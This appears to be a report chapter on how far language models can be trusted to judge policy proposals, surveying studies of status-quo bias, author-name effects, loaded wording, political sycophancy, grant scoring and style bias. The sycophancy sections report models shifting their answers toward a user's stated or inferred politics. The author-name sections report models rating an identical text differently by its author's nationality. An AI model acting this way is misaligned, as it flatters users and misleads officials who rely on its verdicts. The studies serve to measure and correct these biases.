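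A preference for the status quo lowers the scores of almost all proposals, which matters most when the judge has to approve or reject them. A ranking may stay the same if every proposal loses about the same number of points, but proposals for larger changes will probably lose more. Half-price fares could then rank above free fares because they are closer to the city's current policy.

A model's written criticism may show a political lean through which arguments come first or get the most space. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) found that eight models gave moderately more prominence to left-wing and socially liberal arguments in their open-ended answers. On economic questions, 61% of GPT-4o's answers opened with an argument from the left, compared with 52% of Grok 4's. An official can ask for the strongest arguments on each side, but the model will still choose which ones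 those are.

### When a lean is an error

A preference for the status quo can be reasonable. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reserves the term "status quo bias" for an irrational preference, where someone judges an option better because it is the current one. In one of its examples, two groups of Californian electricity customers had service that differed in reliability and price. About 60% of each group preferred the combination they already had, and only about 6% preferred the other group's.

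Their test is to propose a change in the opposite direction. If a bus ticket costs 2 euros and a model rejects lowering the price to 1 euro, the official can ask about raising it to 3. If the model rejects that too, it should explain why 2 euros is better than both. If it gives no good explanation, the official has reason to suspect a bias.

There can be good reasons to keep a price as it is. Changing it might require new ticket machines that cost more than the benefit is worth, or a cut might be hard to reverse if it turns out badly. Bostrom and Ord accept transition costs and risk as possible reasons, but point out that uncertainty alone isn't enough, since a change can also turn out better than expected. An official can check a model's claim about the cost of new machines, but can't check its reasons if it rejects 45 of 48 proposals without explanation.

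People who expect the same results from a policy can still disagree about whether it is desirable, so a model's left-wing or right-wing lean on that question isn't an error in itself. But a model makes an error if its values change its forecast, for example if it predicts more passengers for a left-wing policy than for a right-wing one backed by the same evidence. It also makes an error if a city has told it to put low taxes first and it uses other priorities without saying so.

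A model that agrees with centre parties isn't neutral either. The Centre's position on fares is as open to dispute as the Greens', and a city that elected a left-wing or right-wing council has no reason to want a centrist judge. The official can state the council's priorities in the prompt, then run it again with the opposite priorities. If the verdict should depend on the priorities but stays the same, the model is probably not using them.

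## The same policy text under different authors' names

When an official asks a model to judge a proposal for free buses, telling it who drafted the proposal can change its verdict, even though the name has no bearing on what free buses would do. This is a form of framing sensitivity, like the answers that changed between German and Romansh in Barmettler's referendum test.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether four models judge a text differently depending on its stated author. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare systems and the war in Ukraine. All four then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements from 0 to 100%.

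Four raters each rated ten versions of every statement, which differed only in the author given, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One version gave no author. The others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of four language models by name.

When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of rater and writer. The models had written the statements, and many were probably too mild for another model to reject. Because the scores were already near the maximum, an author label could lower them more than it could raise them.

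Naming "a person from China" as the author lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model tested, had the largest drop across all topics, at 6.2 points. On international relations, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini, though the Mistral figure could be due to chance. Naming a language model as the author changed average agreement by less than one point.

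One of Grok 2's statements argued for recognising Taiwan as an independent state because of its democratic values and right to self-determination. When told the author was "a person", DeepSeek gave the statement 85% and praised its coherence, but noted that it overlooked complications around the One-China policy, under which Taiwan is part of China. When told the author was "a person from China", DeepSeek gave the identical text 0%, explaining that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle.

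All four models are now out of date, so the exact figures don't describe current models. The ratings also measured agreement rather than quality, and a model can agree with a badly argued statement.

### Nationality or mismatch

Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, argues that DeepSeek may have been marking down a mismatch between the author and the position rather than the author's nationality. Germani and Spitale suggest a similar explanation, and some of their results support it. Grok 2 rated its agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare at 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA", because the statement didn't fit the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements when the author was Chinese. But agreement also fell for Chinese authors on public health, where it is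 less clear what view a Chinese person would be expected to hold.

A better test would attribute two opposing texts to each of two authors. Suppose a model rates one statement for Taiwanese independence and one against it, each attributed once to a Chinese author and once to a French author. If the model marks down Chinese authors in general, both statements should lose about the same number of points when attributed to the Chinese author. If it marks down texts whose position is unexpected for the author's nationality, only the statement for independence should lose points.

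Loi ran a test of this kind with political organisations, collecting 2,976 usable ratings from six systems. In one comparison, GPT-6 Sol rated two arguments about American AI policy on a scale from 0 to 1. Each appeared under the name of CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation, and of the College Republicans, a student group:

| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
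| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

CODEPINK's name lowered the first argument's score by 0.28 points but did not lower the second's, so a fixed dislike of CODEPINK can't explain these numbers. Neither can an equal penalty for every mismatch, because the civil rights argument scored almost as high under the Republican name.

The ratings could also reflect both a penalty for CODEPINK's name and a penalty for a mismatch between the group and the argument. If CODEPINK's name always lowers the rating by 0.13 points and a mismatch lowers it by 0.15 for either group, the national security argument loses 0.28 under CODEPINK. The civil rights argument loses 0.13 under CODEPINK and 0.15 under the College Republicans, which leaves the observed gap of 0.02. Alternatively, only CODEPINK may lose points for a mismatch. Ratings with no author named would help separate these explanations, but Loi's test didn't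 include them.

The problem doesn't seem to have gone away in newer models. For GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between two sources changed by more than 0.05 from one text to the other in at least one German and one Swiss comparison. For the older GPT-4o, it never changed by that much.

### When the author's name is evidence

Ignoring the author doesn't always make a judge better. Loi distinguishes claims that readers can check directly from claims they have to take on trust, and argues that the source matters for the second kind.

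Suppose a city official receives two identical proposals for free buses, one from a think tank and one from the bus operators' association. Both include a budget in which higher parking charges replace the 12 million euros in fares. Anyone can check the addition, so both budgets should get the same score. Both proposals also claim, based on an unpublished survey, that free fares would cut car traffic by 15%. The official can't check the survey, so it matters who wrote the proposal. The official has reason to trust the operators' figure less because they would profit from a bigger bus network, and to trust the think tank's figure more if its last five traffic forecasts were accurate.

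The name alone could still mislead, because the operators may have paid for the think tank's report. Knowing who funded the think tank and how accurate it has been is therefore more useful than knowing what type of organisation it is. Its politics might justify a closer look at the survey, but they don't affect whether the budget is correct.

An unexpected author can also make a claim more credible. If an association of car park owners supported higher parking charges, its support would be some evidence in favour of the policy, because the policy would probably cost its members money. Loi adds that this holds only if the association really wrote the text and its members really would lose money.

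Claude Sonnet 4 was inconsistent in how it rated arguments that didn't fit the named author's politics. In exploratory runs, Loi assigned politicians' names to arguments about the debt brake, Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing. The rating of an argument for keeping the brake fell from 0.65 to 0.60 under the name of Saskia Esken, whom the prompt called co-leader of the Social Democrats, because the position didn't fit her party. The rating of an argument for loosening it rose from 0.65 to 0.75 under the name of Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because his apparent change of mind made the case more convincing. The ratings came from successive turns of one conversation, so earlier answers may also have affected later ones.

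Loi's main objection is that a single score can combine three judgments: how good the argument is, how credible the author is, and whether the author really wrote the text. An official who sees only the 0.60 can't tell which judgment lowered it.

### Party labels and loaded words

A party's name has less effect when a model only has to describe a position. *Polistemics* gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash short texts about German parties' positions and asked them to report what each party wanted. In one version, the text under a party's name came from the party furthest from it politically. The models' overall scores stayed within one point of the 97% they got with the correct names, although they softened the parties' language more often.

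The models did worse when the text was vague, averaging 85%. The paper compares real names with labels such as "Party A" and attributes some of the failures to what the models already associated with each party. If a bus proposal doesn't state who pays, a model given the Greens' name may therefore interpret it as charging drivers.

A proposal's vocabulary can also reveal a political side when no author is named. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models paired questions about contested policies. The questions in each pair differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed models.

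The closed models varied widely around their average. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Some reversals may be random, since models occasionally contradicted themselves when they answered the same question again. But all ten models moved on average towards the side whose terms the question used.

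Adding a political assumption to the question had a larger effect. The two sides' versions differed by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for terms alone. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the assumptions can be relevant to the answer. One immigration question might mention pressure on public services and another a contribution to economic growth, and a good judge might answer the two differently.

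An official can run a similar check by submitting the bus proposal twice, once with "free buses" and once with "taxpayer-funded buses". Both terms are accurate, so the score should stay about the same. Polished writing can also raise a score without favouring either side.

### The politics of the person asking

A model may also adjust its judgment to the user, which is called sycophancy. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated two possible causes, the user's political identity and the user's opinion. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items about policy. Some prompts described the user as belonging to a political group, such as "Committed Conservatives", some included an opinion on the item, and some did both. Three models, including two of the 13, scored each reply from -10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

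The table shows the difference between a model's replies to right-wing and left-wing users:

| Model | User's group only | User's opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | -5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The minus sign means that Kimi moved away from the user's stated opinion. Across the 13 models, those that reacted more to the user's group tended to react less to the user's opinion (rank correlation -0.76). A test that used only opinions would have missed Kimi's strong reaction to the user's group.

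Giving a model both pieces of information produced an average shift of 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, which was less than the sum of the two separate effects (6.6 to 10.5 points).

These numbers may overstate the problem for policy work. The prompt specified that the analysis was for this particular user, which may have encouraged the model to tailor its reply. The judges' scores are also rough. They had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings on a sample of 100 replies.

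A single sentence about the user can change how a model answers political questions. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 divisive survey questions. Without information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

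When asked which answer an unidentified user wanted, the models chose the one Democrats preferred 75% of the time. Some of the left-wing lean that questionnaires usually find may therefore come from models adjusting their answers to the kind of person they associate with such questions, often a researcher. However, models' accounts of their own answers aren't always reliable.

The newer models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested also adjust their answers to the user's politics. On a five-point scale, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

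Sycophancy also depends on the subject. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which users revealed their views through small talk. On abortion, GPT-5.5 moved towards every user's position, while Grok 4.3 moved only towards conservatives' positions. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else. On climate change, five of the six systems gave all users nearly the same answer. An official's politics may therefore affect a model's verdict on whether free buses are desirable more than its answers about well-established facts.

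The council's priorities still belong in the prompt, but they shouldn't change a forecast. To check that they don't, the official can ask for the expected change in traffic in two separate conversations, once as a supporter of free buses and once as an opponent. Giving the model a political role probably won't help. In the five models Fu and colleagues tested this way, the role changed the model's starting position but hardly changed how far the user could move it.

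### Removing the names

The simplest remedy is to delete the authors' names, so that a model can't mark down a proposal for having a Chinese author. But an agency should do this for every proposal or for none, because an anonymous proposal might have a small advantage over a named one. Three of the four models in Germani and Spitale's test agreed slightly more with statements without an author than with those from "a person".

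Even without a name, a model may be able to guess a drafter's politics from the proposal, since Timoneda found that the systems could place users on a left-right scale from their views on a single topic. Deleting the name also leaves loaded terms in the text and does not address the official's own politics.

The main drawback of removing names is that it also removes useful evidence. The model can't consider that a proposal came from bus operators who would profit from it, or from a think tank with a good forecasting record. Having people judge the proposals instead wouldn't remove the bias. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source information biased people's judgments of faulty arguments more than models'.

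Loi proposes dividing the assessment instead. For the bus proposal, the official could use two separate conversations. In the first, the official removes the names and asks the model to check the budget and the reasoning, and to list every claim a reader has to take on trust. In the second, the official supplies that list with the author's identity, funding and past forecasts, and asks how much to trust each claim. The author's identity then doesn't affect the budget's score, but the claim of a 15% cut in traffic may deserve less trust if it comes from the bus operators. Loi has not tested whether models can keep the two assessments separate.

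## Grant applications scored by models

Research grant applications closely resemble policy proposals, so they are a useful test of whether a model can judge such proposals. Each application describes work that nobody has done yet, competes for limited money, and has to explain what the money would buy and why the plan should succeed. Funders also keep expert reviewers' scores, which cities rarely have for their transport plans. GPT-5.4 may have memorized the results of the Swiss referendums, but a model is less likely to have memorized the outcomes of grant applications because most are confidential.

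Confidentiality also limits which models researchers can test. They usually can't send applications to a commercial service, so the three grant studies used small and medium-sized open models on computers that the researchers or the funder controlled.

### Rankings compared with reviewers' scores

In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) used 142 applications for medical research fellowships in Sweden, where the law makes such documents public. The applications date from 1994 and are well known because Wennerås and Wold used them in 1997 to show that women had to be much more productive than men to get the same score from reviewers.

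Six models, including Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each application five times on its research question, its method and the applicant's competence. The researchers averaged the scores and compared the resulting rankings with the experts' using a rank correlation, which runs from 1 to -1 like Kendall's tau but usually gives larger numbers. On average, the models' rankings correlated at 0.22 with the experts' and 0.34 with one another. Two expert panels had scored 26 of the applications, and their scores correlated at 0.62, although with so few applications the true figure could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81.

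The models did no better when they read the full application. Gemma had the best correlation, 0.33, when it read only the title and summary, and 0.24 when it read everything. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models were guessing from patterns rather than evaluating the plans. An official can check for the same problem by having a model score several bus proposals in full and then from their summaries alone. If the scores hardly change, the budgets and traffic forecasts in the full versions probably have little influence on them.

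The models' shortcomings only partly explain the low agreement. The researchers removed personal information, so the models had to rate applicants' competence without full information about their careers. The experts' scores are also a doubtful standard if they favoured men, because a good judge shouldn't reproduce that bias.

A newer and much larger study used 2,267 applications from 2023 to two British funders, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and the physical sciences. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested six open models, and Gemma 3 27B again did best. The table shows its average rank correlations with the reviewers who first scored each application and with the panel members who then scored the shortlist:

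| Pair | Reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and the experts' average | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Gemma and a single expert | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Two experts | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Gemma's scores match a single reviewer's slightly less well than another reviewer's do (0.19 against 0.24). Its higher figure of 0.26 is for matching an average, which is easier than matching one person's score. The gap is wider for panel members, but they had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably made them agree more.

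A judge could correlate with a single reviewer more strongly than reviewers correlate with each other, which was 0.24. Each reviewer's score combines a view that reviewers share with personal quirks and chance. Under standard statistical assumptions, a judge that captured only the shared view would correlate with a single reviewer at the square root of 0.24, or 0.49. Gemma's correlation was far lower.

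Thelwall and colleagues also calculated how often Gemma would agree with reviewers about which of two applications was better. Kendall's tau between Gemma's scores and the average reviewer score was between 0.15 and 0.22, depending on the funding round. The share of pairs ranked in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2, so Gemma would pick the application that the reviewers preferred 57 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

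The scores were less useful than the rankings. In one engineering round, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 on a scale from 1 to 6, with a standard deviation of 0.82. Gemma's averaged 4.70, with a standard deviation of 0.29. A funder that used the reviewers' usual pass mark with Gemma's scores could approve or reject almost everything.

Gemma may do better with complete applications, because the researchers had only the sections on the project's vision and approach. They suggest that a model could replace one of the initial reviewers or help find the weakest applications. The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses models for the second task, and people check the results.

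### Flaws planted in applications

*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tests which problems a model overlooks, something a correlation doesn't show. The researchers planted flaws one at a time in six applications to the British engineering funder, using 42 flaws in six categories. One altered budget keeps the same total but has the staff spend 1% of their time on the project instead of 40%. Another change replaces "1,250 participants across 15 different countries" with "many participants across several countries".

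GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, reviewed the altered applications in three set-ups:

- Single pass: the model reads the whole application and writes one review.
- By section: the model separately reviews the research plan, the team, the costs and the ethics, with related sections as context.
- Council: the model plays five characters, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic. They review the application and rank one another's reviews, and a chair combines the results.

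Three other models then checked whether each review had criticised the planted flaw or an obvious consequence of it. Overall, the reviews caught 21.2% of the flaws. The table counts only reviews that clearly identified the flaw, so its figures are slightly lower:

| Planted flaw | Single pass | By section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with the funding call | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 26% | 36% | 25% |
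| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Team's competence | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| All flaws | 15% | 28% | 14% |

The model was best at noticing that an application didn't fit the funding call, the document that states what the funder wants. The researchers planted these flaws by changing the call instead of the application. To find them, the model only had to compare two texts, much like the judges in *PolicyLLM* that had a reference answer. Thorne and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the training data contains many funding calls, so an unusual one stands out.

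The model almost never identified flaws in clarity unless it reviewed the application section by section. No set-up caught unexplained abbreviations or missing connecting phrases. A language model can often work out what an abbreviation means from the context, so it may not flag the missing explanation. A city councillor might be unable to follow a bus proposal full of transport planners' abbreviations.

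Some of these flaws would be hard for anyone to find. A reviewer who sees only the altered text can't know that it used to contain a sentence about a researcher's expertise. Another change replaces "significant boost" with "minor refinement", which could make the application more honest. No experts reviewed the altered applications in the study, so it's unclear whether a person would do much better than 21.2%.

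### Three ways to organise a review

Reviewing by section caught almost twice as many flaws as the other set-ups. Its scores were also more consistent. About half of their variation came from real differences between versions of the applications, compared with 14% for the single pass and 11% for the council. The rest was mostly random variation between runs.

The section-by-section reviews were also harsher, with scores about 1.2 points lower on the six-point scale. A reviewer who complains more will catch more flaws by luck. Vague complaints didn't count as catches, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference. It would help to know how often each set-up made the same complaints about the original applications.

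The council processed about eight times as much text as the single pass and did no better. All five characters were the same model with different instructions, so they probably missed many of the same flaws. Adding more judges doesn't remove such correlated errors. The chair was also supposed to give less weight to comments that differed from the rest. If only the cost analyst noticed that staff would spend 1% of their time on the project, the final review might have left it out.

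### Why the praise was more accurate than the criticism

Thorne and colleagues also compared the model's reviews with real expert reviews of two of the applications. They split the reviews into separate claims and asked experienced reviewers how far they agreed with each one. The reviewers tended to agree more with praise than with criticism, and this tendency was much stronger for the model's claims:

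| Source of the claims | Correlation between praise and agreement | Share of claims that were negative |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.26 | 17% |
| Single pass | 0.43 | 42% |
| By section | 0.61 | 48% |
| Council | 0.73 | 22% |

Praise is probably easier to get right than criticism because applicants describe their own strengths. If an application lists a researcher's publications, the model can use the list to praise the researcher's record. Good criticism requires finding a mistake or an omission and judging whether it matters. The model often raised detailed points about compliance, such as data protection, that experienced reviewers considered too minor to mention.

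Human reviewers also made fewer criticisms, so they may have kept only their strongest ones. But the number of criticisms can't be the whole explanation, because the council made relatively few and still had the largest gap between praise and criticism.

A model that reviews the bus proposal might therefore correctly praise its clear timetable, then object that the proposal has no policy on passenger data and miss that the parking charges don't cover the 12 million euros. An official who checks only the praise would overestimate the model.

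Agreement on praise also doesn't show that a model can recognise a bad plan. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with *SoundnessBench*, a collection of 1,099 real machine learning research proposals. They asked 12 leading models whether the proposed methods were sound and found the models persistently too optimistic.

### Two tests of research ideas

Tests of leading models on research ideas have produced very different results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

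Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. The 77% therefore applies to proposals that one researcher thought clearly differed in quality, and people would agree less on a typical pair.

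Even Fable 5's score of 60% could be mostly luck. If all 19 models tested had guessed at random, the best would have scored about 60% on average. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which is some evidence of real skill.

None of the other 18 models did clearly better than chance, and the lowest score was about 41%. With 92 pairs, random guessing usually gives a score between 40 and 60%, so even a score of 41% doesn't necessarily mean that a model prefers bad proposals.

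The results look much better in *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for generating ideas for AI research. Three experts scored 72 ideas on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.57 among the experts themselves. Astra matched the experts about as well as they matched one another on every quality except soundness, which here means whether the core argument holds.

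If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.59 means that Astra and the experts would put about 70% of randomly chosen pairs in the same order. That is about ten percentage points higher than the 60% in *TASTE*, even though *TASTE* used pairs that should have been easier.

### What could explain the difference

Stronger models are an obvious explanation for the difference between the two studies. In *InsightPro*, agreement with the experts was lowest for the small Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.43, and rose with model strength. GPT-6 Astra is also newer than the models in *TASTE*. But the studies had no judge in common, so it's unclear how much of the difference model strength explains.

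The choice of proposals probably matters too. The ideas in *InsightPro* came from six systems, some of which probably produced better ideas than others. In *TASTE*, all the proposals came from one system, and Opus 4.6 had already filtered out those it rated as weak. The remaining differences were probably hard for models to detect. An official would face the same problem if they used a model to draft ten bus proposals, kept the three it rated highest, and asked a similar model which of them was best.

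The models also had different tasks. In *InsightPro*, they scored each quality separately using a definition, while in *TASTE* they gave one overall preference. Each *TASTE* proposal responded to a question about AI safety, and the models were told not to focus on how well it answered that question. They often did so anyway. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that responded to the same question, although there were only 18 such pairs. Changing the order of two proposals also shifted some models' stated preferences by up to 25 points.

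The *InsightPro* comparison may also overstate how well the model did relative to the experts. If Liu and colleagues compared Astra with the average of the three experts, a fourth expert as reliable as the others would have reached about 0.67, not 0.57. Astra's 0.59 would then be somewhat worse than an expert's result.

The studies agree more closely on soundness. In *TASTE*, the most common specific reason researchers disagreed (23%) was that they had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. The *InsightPro* experts also found soundness the hardest quality to agree on. Both results suggest that people, as well as models, find it difficult to judge whether a plan would work.

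A soundness score can also depend on how fully someone has written up an idea. Liu and colleagues had short descriptions expanded into detailed plans without changing the core idea. The average soundness score for one version of their system rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while scores for the ideas' contribution hardly changed. Part of the rise may be deserved, since a longer plan can fill gaps in the argument, but part may be style bias.

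The human scores in *TASTE* aren't a perfect standard either. A commenter on the paper calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. In 17% of the researchers' disagreements, the cause was a misreading by one of them.

### From research plans to policy proposals

Checking an application against a funding call is probably the part of grant scoring that carries over best to policy proposals. A city can give a model its transport strategy and ask where a bus proposal departs from it. The model can also review the proposal section by section, as long as each section comes with the information needed to judge it. If the lost fares are in one chapter and the parking income is in another, a model that reads them separately can't tell whether the budget adds up.

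The rankings of grant applications are harder to transfer to policy proposals. Grant reviewers usually work from the funder's published criteria, which often include whether the research is new, while a city may prefer a bus scheme that has already worked elsewhere. A funder can also support hundreds of projects and expect some to fail, but a city has only one bus network, and its residents have to live with the result even if they opposed the plan.

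Differences in values probably also matter more for policy proposals than for grant applications. In *TASTE*, 21% of the researchers' disagreements came from giving different weight to things like a project's importance and its chance of success, even though they all worked in the same field and had no personal stake in the proposals. People affected by a policy, such as drivers and bus passengers, would have more to disagree about.

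An official can still borrow the method of planting flaws. For example, the official could take an old bus proposal that colleagues consider sound and make four altered copies:

- one that no longer states who pays for the lost fares
- one that gives the loss as 1.2 million euros in the summary and 12 million in the budget
- one that leaves out the alternative of half-price fares
- one that schedules the new service before the city has hired the drivers

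The official should have the model review the original and each altered copy several times, and ask a colleague who hasn't read the proposal to review some of the copies. A complaint that appears in the reviews of an altered copy but not in those of the original is good evidence that the model noticed the flaw. The colleague's reviews show which flaws a person would have caught.

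## Proposals with strong presentation and weak content

A judge that misses planted flaws in a grant application might also give a weak proposal a high score because it reads well. Style bias is a change in score caused by presentation when the content stays the same. To measure it, a tester has to vary presentation and content separately. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 600 research ideas in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, mainly to see whether model judges reward good ideas or good presentation.

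Researchers took ideas from papers at two leading machine learning conferences and used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to prepare 15 versions of each. Some changed only the style, some only the content, and some both.

### One bus proposal in six versions

The same design applied to an invented policy brief might look like this:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | The city will end bus fares in January. It will lose 12 million euros a year and make this up by raising parking charges from 2 to 3 euros an hour. |
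| Enriched | The plain text, plus: Drivers now pay for 15 million hours of parking a year. The city expects 14 million at the new price, which would bring in 42 million euros instead of 30 million. |
| Hollow | The city will end bus fares in January, and a balanced, sustainable mix of income will comfortably cover the cost. |
| Flawed | The plain text, plus: The new price will halve the hours that drivers park, and the extra income will replace the lost fares. |
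| Grand | In January, the city will open a new era of mobility by ending bus fares. It will lose 12 million euros a year and make this up through a historic rise in parking charges, from 2 to 3 euros an hour. |
| Grand and hollow | In January, the city will open a new era of mobility by ending bus fares, and a visionary mix of income will cover the cost. |

The grand version contains the same plan as the plain one, so it should get the same score. The enriched version should score higher than the plain one, and the hollow and flawed versions should score lower. The flaw takes a moment to find. If drivers park for half as many hours, the city will earn 22.5 million euros from parking, 7.5 million less than it does now.

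Ji and colleagues calculated three measures from the judges' scores:

- Style gap: the average difference in score between a restyled version and a neutral paraphrase. An ideal judge would have a gap of 0.
- Recognition of better content: how often the judge scores enriched above plain, plain above hollow, and plain above flawed.
- Content over style: how often a plainly written version with better content beats a weaker one in persuasive wording, such as plain against grand and hollow.

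The style gap measures the size of a score difference, regardless of its direction. If grand wording raises one proposal from 6 to 7 and lowers another from 7 to 6, the gap is 1, even though the wording gave no advantage on average. Random variation in the scores also increases the gap. The other two measures count a tie as a failure, so a judge that often gives both versions the same score can get far less than 50% without ever preferring the worse version.

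### Results by model

These are the results when the judges received only the text of the idea:

| Judge | Style gap | Better content recognised | Content over style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.78 | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.31 | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.35 | 2% | 1% |
| AI-Scientist | 0.48 | 45% | 72% |
| OpenReviewer | 0.49 | 16% | 61% |

The last two are models for reviewing research, both built on Llama 3.1 8B.

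The paper's title overstates these results. If persuasive wording rescued weak ideas, judges should pick the stronger idea less often when the weaker one has that wording. Four of the six judges picked the stronger idea more often, and for the other two the difference was one percentage point. The comparison isn't exact, because the two measures use different pairs, and the pairs where the weaker idea has the persuasive wording may differ more in content. The judges may also have counted the hype against the weaker idea.

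More seriously, the judges often failed to reward better content at all. The four general-purpose models rewarded it in only 50% of pairs, on average, across all three test conditions. The smallest model did best, so a larger model isn't necessarily a safer choice.

Giving the models related papers didn't reliably help either. When DeepSeek-V3.2 also received the titles and abstracts of 50 papers related to the idea, its recognition of better content fell from 76% to 40%. OpenReviewer did even worse with papers from the idea's general field, never scoring the better version higher. It was probably giving almost every version the same score, which would also explain why its style gap fell to 0.08, normally a good sign.

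Style also affected which ideas would have been selected. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas written in a different style, about five of the top 30 (roughly 16%) changed, though some of those changes may be random.

Some of the score changes may also be justified. Human annotators thought the rewriting had preserved the content in about nine out of ten cases. For the version with the most hype, they thought the quality had changed in 7 of 40 cases. None of the six judges is a leading model, so the exact figures are a poor guide to the results an official would get from the strongest models today.

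### Formatting and confident wording

Language models can favor a proposal for its layout as well as its language. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models chose the formatted answer 73 to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, close to the 57% for two human annotators.

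Length had a less consistent effect. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models tended to prefer answers padded to almost three times the length, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. All five models nearly always preferred a complete answer to one that stopped partway through, so they weren't judging by length alone.

Newer models still respond to confident wording. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, took 504 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in a confident and a cautious style. Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10:

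| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's average scores for the two styles differed by only 0.4 points, but the acceptance threshold of 4.5 fell between them, so the difference changed many decisions. Claude would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 3% only in the cautious one.

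Cautious wording lowered scores more than confident wording raised them. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions clearly above the originals. The cautious rewriting also changed the text more, raising the frequency of hedging words such as "may" and "suggests" from 1.5 to 13.6 per thousand words.

Hedging can change the content of a claim as well as its style, especially in a policy proposal. "Free buses will cut traffic by 5%" and "free buses may cut traffic by about 5%" are different forecasts, and the second is probably more honest. A judge that scores the second lower rewards drafters for overclaiming, whether or not this is called style bias.

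Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident versions, but it agreed with human reviewers of the original papers slightly more than those reviewers agreed with each other. Testing only for agreement with experts would therefore have missed this preference.

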